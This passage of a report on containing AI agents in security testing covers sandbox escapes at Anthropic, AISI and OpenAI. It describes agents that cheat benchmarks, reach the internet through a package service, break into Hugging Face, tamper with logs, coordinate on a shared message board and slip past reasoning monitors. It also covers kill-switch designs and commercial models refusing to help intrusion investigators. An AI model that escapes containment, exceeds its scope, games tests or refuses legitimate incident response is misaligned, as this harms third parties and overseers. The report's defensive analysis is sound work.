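The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so even a clear rule at the start might have had little effect by the end, but the experiment didn't test that. Opus 4.7 responded much better. It engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays, in 23% when a notice on the system said access was not permitted, and in none when a firm note from the operator prohibited it.

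Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in real use, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models had correctly described the situation as fake in some way before they did harm. Even so, a security team couldn't accept a boundary that fails under pressure in about a third of runs.

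A second model that checks each action does better than an instruction, but not reliably. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the recorded incidents. The automated check from its coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the check's instructions permitted ordinary security exercises. Another monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This result supports XBOW's decision to hide the agent's reasons from the Guardian, but also suggests that the Guardian will miss some actions.

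Anthropic's standard cybersecurity filters would have stopped all three incidents it tested. But they react to the exercise's opening instructions, so they would also stop legitimate tests.

A blocked network connection stays blocked whatever the model concludes about its surroundings. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The evidence therefore supports XBOW's claim about where to enforce the scope. Instructions are still useful, because a network rule can't stop an agent from deleting a customer's records on a site it is allowed to attack. XBOW itself puts safety instructions in every prompt.

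### The cost of strict isolation

Isolating test agents from the internet can make tests less realistic. For one set of exercises, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* on these exercises records 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

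In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access from its sandbox, so no agent had to break out to get online. A configuration check would have caught Anthropic's mistake, but here it would only have confirmed that the sandbox was set up as intended. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid the internet or to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. It is now building finer network controls for these exercises, and staff must justify internet access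 each time.

Isolation can also make a task impossible, and agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to complete them. Anthropic's research model turned to the wider internet after the environment shut down its target, which was set to run for only 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a command for abandoning a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns. The model in the January incident had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. A working way to quit takes little effort to add, and anyone who closes off an agent's other options should probably provide one.

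Most useful tests need at least a few connections outside the sandbox. Each connection solves a practical problem but also gives the security team something else to protect.

| What the agent needs | A narrower way to supply it | What the team must then secure |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | An internal service with approved packages | The service, and the packages on it |
| A target | A simulation, or a live system whose owner has agreed | The scope labels and, on a live system, the owner's data |
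| Access to its model | One permitted connection | The key, and any sensitive data sent to the model |
| Accounts on other services | A proxy that adds the credentials | The proxy, which now holds every key |
| Live data | A copy with the sensitive parts removed | The copy, and the process that removes them |

OpenAI had chosen the first of these options, an internal package service, and its models broke out through that service in July. XBOW therefore advises companies to assume that an agent may attack the proxy and the sandbox. CrowdStrike doesn't approve a harness with a new way of acting until that way has its own check. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts many open-source cloud projects, describes reusable methods for limiting and auditing agents' outbound traffic as still evolving.

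A laboratory could avoid the package problem by copying the necessary software into the sandbox before a run and then closing the connection. But AISI points out that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need. An agent limited to the tools its testers thought of may fail an exercise that a real attacker would complete, so the testers would underestimate the danger.

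## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the sandbox rebuilt after it

OpenAI gave its agents an internal service that supplied software packages, so that they could install software during tests without internet access. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test exploited flaws in that service, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

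Most of what is known about OpenAI's internal decisions comes from a technical report it published on 26 August. The company hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check the report's main findings.

### The intended sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks and measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block cyberattacks in its released products, to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part in the incident. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that OpenAI also sells with its usual safeguards.

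Each run had its own container, with a command line and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents without internet access requested software from Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which fetched packages from the internet and passed them on. Some other workloads could also load web pages through a cache with its own rules.

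Artifactory needed an internet connection to work, so the agents' isolation depended on Artifactory's security. Many runs also logged in to it with the same credential, which let them write files as well as read them. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore leave each other messages there without exploiting any flaw.

### From the first warnings to the shutdown

The problems began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed for its task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet.

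| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
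| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory crash, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline and began to rebuild it |
| 7 July | Responders had blocked the flaws they knew about | Resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response listed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | No response listed |
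| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found credentials that linked their agents to the intrusion | Informed Hugging Face and blocked all new ExploitGym runs |
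| 23 July | Staff reported that all workloads using the research model's family had stopped | Locked down the models |
| 29 July | Staff found one more version of the model still running | Shut it down |

It took about a day to stop the test and much longer to stop the models. OpenAI says it ended all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it on 25 July, but a company can only shut down the copies it knows about, and the last version turned up four days later.

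The events of 19 July also show how much agents can do while people investigate. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research cloud.

### Isolation, detection and judgement

The isolation failed where OpenAI had made an exception for packages. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, and it got out through Artifactory instead.

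The rebuild earlier that month had removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known flaws, but a service with its own internet connection still accepted requests from agents trained to find software flaws. Agents had regained internet access by 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

Detection was patchy. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work but not on these tests, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's timeline lists no alert between 8 July and 19 July, when agents were using the internet and breaking into another company. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. The gap also went well beyond this case. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised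 activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

On 27 June, however, the tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced the activity to the test and the message board but mistakenly let the run continue. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and nobody discovered this until the service crashed eight days later.

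Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to scan computers for weaknesses, so the alert may have looked like normal test activity. Only someone who knew exactly which machines were in scope could have seen that something was wrong.

One team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI says its existence wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July crash. They seem to have treated the crash as a compromised server, although the earlier reports would have pointed to agents that kept working together to get out. OpenAI's wording about its own responsibility varies. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

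Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. A week later, OpenAI had proof of an administrator-level compromise and did stop and rebuild, but the agents got out again. An earlier halt would have helped only if OpenAI had also used the time to ask whether the agents needed a live package service.

### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face published its own technical timeline in late July, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed". OpenAI contributed to the timeline, according to Fortune (2026), so the two companies' accounts aren't fully independent.

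According to Crosley's summary of the account in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, the agents accessed five datasets whose names all suggested a connection to ExploitGym. They didn't affect any models, datasets or packages that Hugging Face offers to customers. OpenAI's report, published a month later, adds that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

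A network rule that admitted only listed systems protected Hugging Face's production database. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had collected credentials for production databases, so the rule seems to have worked even against an intruder with the password.

The agents also relied on mistakes by people who had nothing to do with the test. They found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. They also launched part of the attack from a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Hugging Face described it as a public sandbox for evaluating code. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the company's platform "was not compromised in any way".

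Tom's Hardware criticised OpenAI for taking ten days to tell Hugging Face who was behind the attack. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it found the link. If that is right, the delay came almost entirely from OpenAI not noticing what its agents were doing, which is a worse sign for the sandbox than slow disclosure would be.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a habit of cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. Its evidence is strongest for the role of the seemingly impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that used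 more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the board.

Training had encouraged some of this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

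Most of the agents had already cheated to get the piece of text that counts as an answer. But they had read about the public version of ExploitGym, which also checks whether an agent found the text in the intended way, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores.

Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but carried on to get the solution. Another hesitated, then treated a fellow agent's message to proceed as permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent instead of a human attacker. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

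Two outside organisations reviewed the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

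Two METR staff and Greenblatt, from Redwood, spent only six days at OpenAI's offices for the review, according to their statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they studied how the models behaved and concentrated on one week in July, so OpenAI is still the only source for who knew what in May and June. More may emerge from the Alabama attorney general's investigation, which has included a subpoena to OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

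### Tests of the production safeguards

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its released products would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test that measures how often a model attacks computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the harness and instructions from a released product. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop" to less than one hundredth of the original with the product's set-up. Its report calls the product Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in one place and ChatGPT in another.

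OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident. The reviewer is a second model that checks tool calls needing extra permissions before the harness runs them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI's current monitors of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The company calls the harness and reviewer results preliminary. It doesn't give the number of runs, the original rate or how much the results varied, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. The comparison changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. This matters because instructions can wear off, as the scope reminders did within a few turns in Anthropic's replays.

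Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of agents would attack outside systems under the research set-up and 0.1% under the product's. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one attacks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

One may be all it takes if the agents can share what they find.

OpenAI ran these tests after improving its monitors specifically to catch the behaviour its investigation had uncovered, so their success is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of escape. The automatic reviewer examined recordings, so the agents never had to respond to a refusal. In a live run, agents this persistent might have tried another route. The replay could also understate the reviewer's effectiveness, because blocking an early action might have prevented all the later ones. OpenAI doesn't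 report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged, which matters in a test where almost everything looks like an attack.

Paging the security team earlier would have helped only if someone had acted on the page. Staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and let the run continue.

### Independent controls

OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another, and that these should cover prevention, detection and response. The arithmetic explains why independence matters so much. Suppose an agent can get past each of three barriers once in 100 attempts. If the barriers are independent, it gets past all three in

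0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one attempt in a million. Now suppose that one shared service offers a way around all three, and that an agent finds a flaw in the service once in 100 attempts. The agent then escapes about once in 100 attempts, however good the barriers are. A fourth barrier would hardly help if the same service also led around it.

Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, communicate across separate sandboxes and obtain more powerful credentials. It also connected test runs that should have been isolated from each other. On 19 July, an agent running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access.

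The monitoring wasn't fully separate either, since the secrets that agents read that day included credentials for the monitoring tool. The incident's best example of an effective control was the network rule protecting Hugging Face's database. The rule didn't depend on the password being secret, so it still worked when the password leaked.

### The case against a live package service

Several outside experts thought the sandbox should never have had a route to the internet. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying that such tests need a "true air gap", which means running them on machines with no physical connection to the internet or other systems. Security specialist Jake Williams told TechCrunch that a model able to do what these agents did "was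 not fully contained in a sandbox", according to Tom's Hardware.

Neither of them says outright that the package service was unnecessary, but an air gap would rule out any service with a live internet connection. In its defence, OpenAI says that some workloads needed packages or web pages, and that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

OpenAI's next steps support the critics. It blocked its research containers from using Artifactory on 20 July and later removed the service from that environment. By October it was training its most advanced models offline. The live connection therefore seems to have been a convenience that OpenAI could replace, though at considerable cost, rather than something its research depended on.

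Even with an air gap, agents could still have used an internal package service as a message board and attacked other machines on the same side of the gap, including OpenAI's own.

### The rebuilt environment

OpenAI said in August that, immediately after the incident, it had paused runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. The August technical report set out a new design for OpenAI's research systems, and the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the strengthened version on 23 October.

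| Weakness in July | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet through a package service | Training and testing of frontier models take place offline |
| The outbound network controls trusted that service | Two separate layers of network limits, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster |
| Agents took control of the machine around their sandbox | High-risk code runs in hardened virtual machines, and the network limits should hold even if an agent takes one over |
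| Supporting services offered a less protected route | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces these services |
| Monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests | They cover all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff learned of new flaws after agents had used them | OpenAI's own models keep trying to break out |

Under the new design, a workload also can't change its own network limits. On 19 July, agents had used stolen credentials to create new connections between OpenAI's cloud and the internet, so a limit that an administrator's password could remove would have offered little protection.

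On 20 September, after OpenAI had announced its first round of improvements, a research model briefly gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. A misconfiguration had also caused the incidents at Anthropic. Misconfiguration is a more ordinary problem than an unknown flaw in a vendor's software, and it can recur whenever somebody changes the system, which is the best argument for testing the boundary continually instead of approving it once.

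In its own testing, OpenAI found ways out of the hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for agents to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI was right to look for these problems before agents in its next training runs could find them. But the results mean that even a hardened virtual machine can't be the only barrier.

OpenAI can't prove that no escape route remains by testing the sandbox with its own models, because the tests only find weaknesses that current models can find, and the sandbox will also have to contain future models. METR and Redwood Research also examined the rebuilt system and reported several new vulnerabilities on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

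The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made similar changes after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how the institute designs its tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it did this work and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Although AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose and OpenAI had not, both decided that their agents had too much access and too little supervision.

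### What carries over to company security agents

The incident provides almost no evidence of how often a company's security agent would attack somebody else. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards, told the agents to hack, given them tasks that may have had no solution and let many of them work for an unusually long time. A triage agent, by contrast, reads emails and logs, normally runs on a released model and can pass a difficult case to an analyst.

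According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sandboxes are the main safeguard during research, while customers rely more on protections against misuse and misaligned behaviour. A company that uses OpenAI's models has the protections that were missing in July, although the public evidence that they would have prevented this incident is still preliminary. GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can buy, took part with reduced safeguards and independently reproduced one of the research model's attacks on Hugging Face, so secret models aren't the only ones capable of such attacks.

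The weakness in the package service also applies to other services that company agents share, such as ticket queues, log stores and chat channels. If several agents can write to a service, they can use it to pass messages to each other, and if the service has its own internet connection, a flaw in it could let them reach the internet. Separate credentials for each agent would limit what one agent can do with another's access and make it easier to trace which agent did what. The network design should still account for the possibility that an agent takes over a shared service.

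Persistence is also likely to become more common, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. OpenAI says its previous models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model built for long jobs often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A SOC agent with the same habit might try to get around being denied permission to disable an account.

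Security teams will face the same difficulty as OpenAI's on-call staff, because a security agent's legitimate work can look like an attack, especially if the agent tests defences. A team can decide in advance which events will stop a run, such as any contact with a machine outside the agreed scope, so that nobody has to work out during an alert whether the agent's behaviour is normal. Since the incident, OpenAI has required staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

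Safeguards that are too broad can block the people investigating an attack as well as the attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, American commercial models refused to help, and it used a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) instead, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies that plan to use an agent in an emergency should check beforehand whether its model will work with real evidence of an intrusion.

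## Kill switches: OpenAI's Control Room and two enterprise products

In July, OpenAI needed about a day to stop one test and several more days to find the last running copy of the model used in it. Companies build kill switches to make shutdowns faster and more certain. A kill switch acts from outside the model, so it works the same way whatever caused the agent to misbehave.

The effect of a kill switch depends on what it cuts off. An agent needs a model to choose each step, a running program to carry it out, credentials for other systems and a network connection to reach them. Removing any one of these interrupts the agent but usually leaves something else running.

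### Model calls, processes, credentials and networks

Suppose a security agent concludes that an intruder has stolen 40 employees' passwords. It writes and runs a short program that disables the 40 accounts one by one. After ten accounts have been disabled, an analyst sees that the agent misread the evidence and that no passwords were stolen.

| What the analyst cuts off | What stops at once | What can continue |
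|---|---|---|
| Model calls | The agent's next decision | The program, which disables the other 30 accounts without consulting the model |
| The process | The harness and the programs running under it | Programs the agent started on other machines, and requests already sent |
| Credentials | New logins | Anything that a still-valid login permits |
| The network | New requests to other systems | The agent's work on whatever it can reach locally |

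The first ten employees stay locked out in every case.

Blocking model calls is the most general way to stop an agent. The harness needs a new model response before every step, so without one the agent can't plan anything else, whatever tools it has. Control Room and the two enterprise products all use this method. It doesn't stop work that no longer needs a model, such as a program the agent has already started or a task it has scheduled for later.

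Ending the process would be the best choice in this example, because it also ends the program. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, staff can delete the machine and everything in it. Without a sandbox, they have to find what the agent started elsewhere. They may also have to turn off the software that restarts crashed programs, or it will restart the agent.

Removing an agent's credentials works wherever the agent is running, but often with a delay, because a login service normally gives a program a token, a temporary pass that other systems accept until it expires. Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes a kill switch in its support pages that stops an agent from obtaining new tokens. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises its access.

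GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, a guide to managing agents, calls revoking an agent a "permanent kill switch", but the agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire. If a token lasts an hour and an administrator revokes the agent after ten minutes, the agent could keep using the token for another 50 minutes. Shorter-lived tokens shorten this period. Other systems could also check every request with the login service, but then they'd stop working whenever that service did.

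Cutting the network protects everyone outside the agent's machine, including companies that have nothing to do with the task. It does less to protect the machine itself, where the agent can still alter or delete files. If staff restore the connection without ending the process, the agent may resume what it was doing.

The best argument for a switch that acts on several of these together is that an analyst rarely knows in the first minute which one will stop the harm.

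### A typed request to stop

A user can also ask the agent to stop, but this isn't a kill switch. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting messages after Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected it to a real email inbox. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* describes screenshots in which Yue typed several commands, including "do not do that", without effect. Yue had to run to the computer and stop the agent by hand.

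Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored a safety rule Yue had set. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said the same set-up had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox".

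A typed request reaches the model as text added to the original task and everything the agent has read since. The model may give it too little weight, as Mythos 5 did with reminders about scope in Anthropic's replays. The agent may also be partway through a series of actions when the request arrives.

PC Gamer quotes a user on X who says the single word "stop" would have made OpenClaw abort its current task, and repeating it would have stopped any others in the queue. If so, OpenClaw probably has ordinary code that watches for the word, and Yue was typing in a window where "stop" would have worked but used other words, which went to the model instead. A user in a hurry can't be expected to know which words work, so an emergency control should be a separate button.

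A kill switch should also work remotely. Yue's remote attempts failed, and she had to get to the machine to stop the process. Revoking the agent's access to the email account from a phone might have worked, although an unexpired token could have delayed the effect.

### How Control Room stops a research job

OpenAI announced a more systematic kill switch in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and stops model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. The system connects every research job that uses inference (running a model to produce output), including agents practising tasks during training, tests of finished models and data processing.

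The tracking may prove as valuable as the stopping. A complete central list would have shown the copy that staff overlooked in July.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains how a halt order travels after a monitoring alert:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and finds a possible problem.
2. Depending on the risk, the monitoring system alerts staff or pauses the job directly.
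3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room.
4. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission.
5. The engine finds that the job is marked as stopped and refuses the request.

The stop order never goes to the agent, so the agent can't ignore it or argue with it. Even an agent that has taken over its own sandbox still needs the engine to produce its next output. A stop command that runs inside the sandbox is weaker, because an agent with enough access could block it.

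The engine can take up to 35 seconds to refuse. 凤凰网 attributes the delay to a cache in the permission check. The cache stores a recent result for a short time so that the software doesn't have to repeat the check for every request. A job can therefore continue briefly after Control Room withdraws its permission. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

Control Room also fails closed, which means that if it goes down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses the affected jobs until the service returns. An agent therefore gains nothing by crashing Control Room, because that would cut off its own model. It could still gain by altering the list of permitted jobs if the system didn't detect the change.

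The fail-closed rule covers fewer workloads than the tracking. OpenAI says Control Room connects every research inference workload, while 凤凰网 reports that the fail-closed rule covers all research jobs involving frontier models and is still being extended to the rest. Neither applies to the models that customers use. OpenAI says those run on a more centralised system, which already has its own ways to take a model offline and respond to emergencies.

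Control Room stops a model's output but doesn't undo or end what that output has already started. A program running in the sandbox could continue, so the network limits around the sandbox still have to work. The design also works only where OpenAI's own engine runs the model, so a copy on another company's computers could run without Control Room's permission.

### Why 35 seconds is the short part

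Before a halt order can go out, a person or software must notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a time for each stage. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. If it is a highest-priority alert, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

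The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* runs the two periods together, but they are separate and can follow one another. If both take the full half hour and Control Room then needs its full 35 seconds, the total is

1,800 + 1,800 + 35 = 3,635 seconds

and Control Room accounts for about 1% of it. At the average rate at which agents read OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July, they would read one or two in 35 seconds and about 170 in an hour.

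The sum is only an illustration, because the figures come from different months and cover different things.

| Figure | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, a target | From concerning activity surfacing in the monitoring system to an alert | Training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools |
| 30 minutes, a rule | From paging staff to a pause, unless they show that the alert is false | The most severe alerts from that monitoring |
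| 35 seconds, a maximum | From the halt order to the end of model output | Research jobs connected to Control Room |
| 20%, an estimate | The cost of monitoring, as a share of the inference compute being monitored | Internal research |

The first clock starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, so it also leaves out any time the agent spent misbehaving before a detector reacted.

Detection also accounts for most of the expense. OpenAI starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more capable and more expensive automated investigators. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response: the detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

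At the August estimate of 20%, a laboratory running monitored agents on 1,000 chips would need the computing power of roughly 200 more to monitor them. This overhead varies widely between workloads. An OpenAI spokesperson said that it reflects internal research and that the company will not pass the cost on to customers, The Next Web reports. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the 20% can't be converted into a share of its total computing bill.

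OpenAI has since added similar monitoring to all customer requests in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The August estimate doesn't cover this monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. That matters more for stopping a future agent than a few seconds of caching delay, because nobody will send a halt order for behaviour they haven't detected.

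#### The automatic stop that failed in September

The 20 September incident that led OpenAI to halt training shows that the stages can fail separately. A research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

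Detection took no more than half its target time, and a person responded almost immediately. About 90% of the delay came after that. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run lasted about five times as long as the rule allowed. Staff may have assumed the automatic stop had worked. Whatever the reason, a halt order needs confirmation from outside the agent, such as a check that the job has made no further model calls, and somebody has to review that confirmation.

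Control Room came about seven weeks later. If it had stopped the run 35 seconds after the person acknowledged the alert, the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes, and those 35 seconds would have made up only about 3% of that time.

#### Taking people out of the decision

The only other way to save much time is to let the monitoring system order the halt. In August, OpenAI described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal and was also writing clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 September that the process still depended on people. By 20 September OpenAI had an automatic stop, which failed. Control Room, as described in November, includes monitoring that can pause a job directly.

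Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless work. OpenAI accepted this when it restored access to a model built for very long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A monitor follows the work from start to finish and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

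This arrangement works well when a wrong pause delays a user by a few minutes. But it relies on the user checking carefully, and approval can become a habit. For a research job that may be attacking another company, it makes more sense to pause first and require a reason to restart.

### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

Most companies don't own the engine that runs their models, so they can't copy Control Room exactly. They can instead send all their agents' requests through a model proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the model. MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' business systems, offers a kill switch there. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how the switch works. It is available only to customers who run their own copy of MuleSoft's Omni Gateway.

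The company first registers each agent under a unique name and ID, and links it to the proxies it uses. Its login service issues the agent a signed token that identifies the agent and the person it is acting for. The proxy verifies this token whenever the agent sends the model a request.

Two separate policies use that identity. Rogue Agent Detection checks for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, prompt injection and anything else the customer describes in a rule. A person then reads the flagged agent's history and either clears the flags or quarantines the agent. Agent Kill Switch blocks a quarantined agent's access to every proxy that has the kill switch policy. An administrator can lift the block from the same page, and the platform logs who did what.

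MuleSoft says that quarantine works "instantly" and that customers can undo a false positive in seconds. "Instantly" here means once a reviewer confirms the quarantine. The product doesn't quarantine agents without human review, so a flagged agent keeps its access until then. If the flag appears at 2 a.m. and the first analyst arrives at 8 a.m., the agent keeps its access for at least six hours. MuleSoft's reviewers also have no equivalent of OpenAI's 30-minute rule unless the customer writes one.

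The product depends on careful configuration. Without detection rules, the first policy passes every request and detects nothing, and a custom rule without a description has no effect. Both policies must read the agent's identity from the same part of the token. Otherwise, an analyst could quarantine the identity that the detector flagged while the kill switch checks for a different one. By default, the system waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and type of problem, so if an analyst misses one alert, the problem can go unnoticed for that long.

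#### One request, one session, one agent or a whole account

Stops differ in scope as well as position. The narrowest blocks a single request, as Agent-Lock does when it rejects an action. A broader stop pauses one session without affecting the agent's other work, as OpenAI's monitor for long tasks does. Blocking an agent ends all its sessions. Blocking an account, such as the company's account with a model provider, stops every agent and assistant that relies on it.

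MuleSoft describes the switch as acting on an agent. Its rule matches one identity character for character and cannot be set for a particular session. Suppose a triage agent is working on 200 alerts at once under one identity, and a hostile email misleads it in one of them. Quarantine would stop work on all 200. That is safer if the other sessions may have the same problem, but if the email affected only one, the other 199 stop unnecessarily.

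A SOC could reduce the disruption from stopping an agent by running several copies under separate identities, perhaps one for each office or type of alert. Analysts could then stop one copy and leave the rest working. The company would have more identities to register and review, but that work is easier to do before an attack than during one.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike (2026) announced a competing product on 4 November. The company says its AI Kill Switch will "deliver quick control over AI model access" and lay the foundation for coordinated containment of agents across Falcon, its security platform. Coordinated containment is still planned, so the product's only present function is control of model access.

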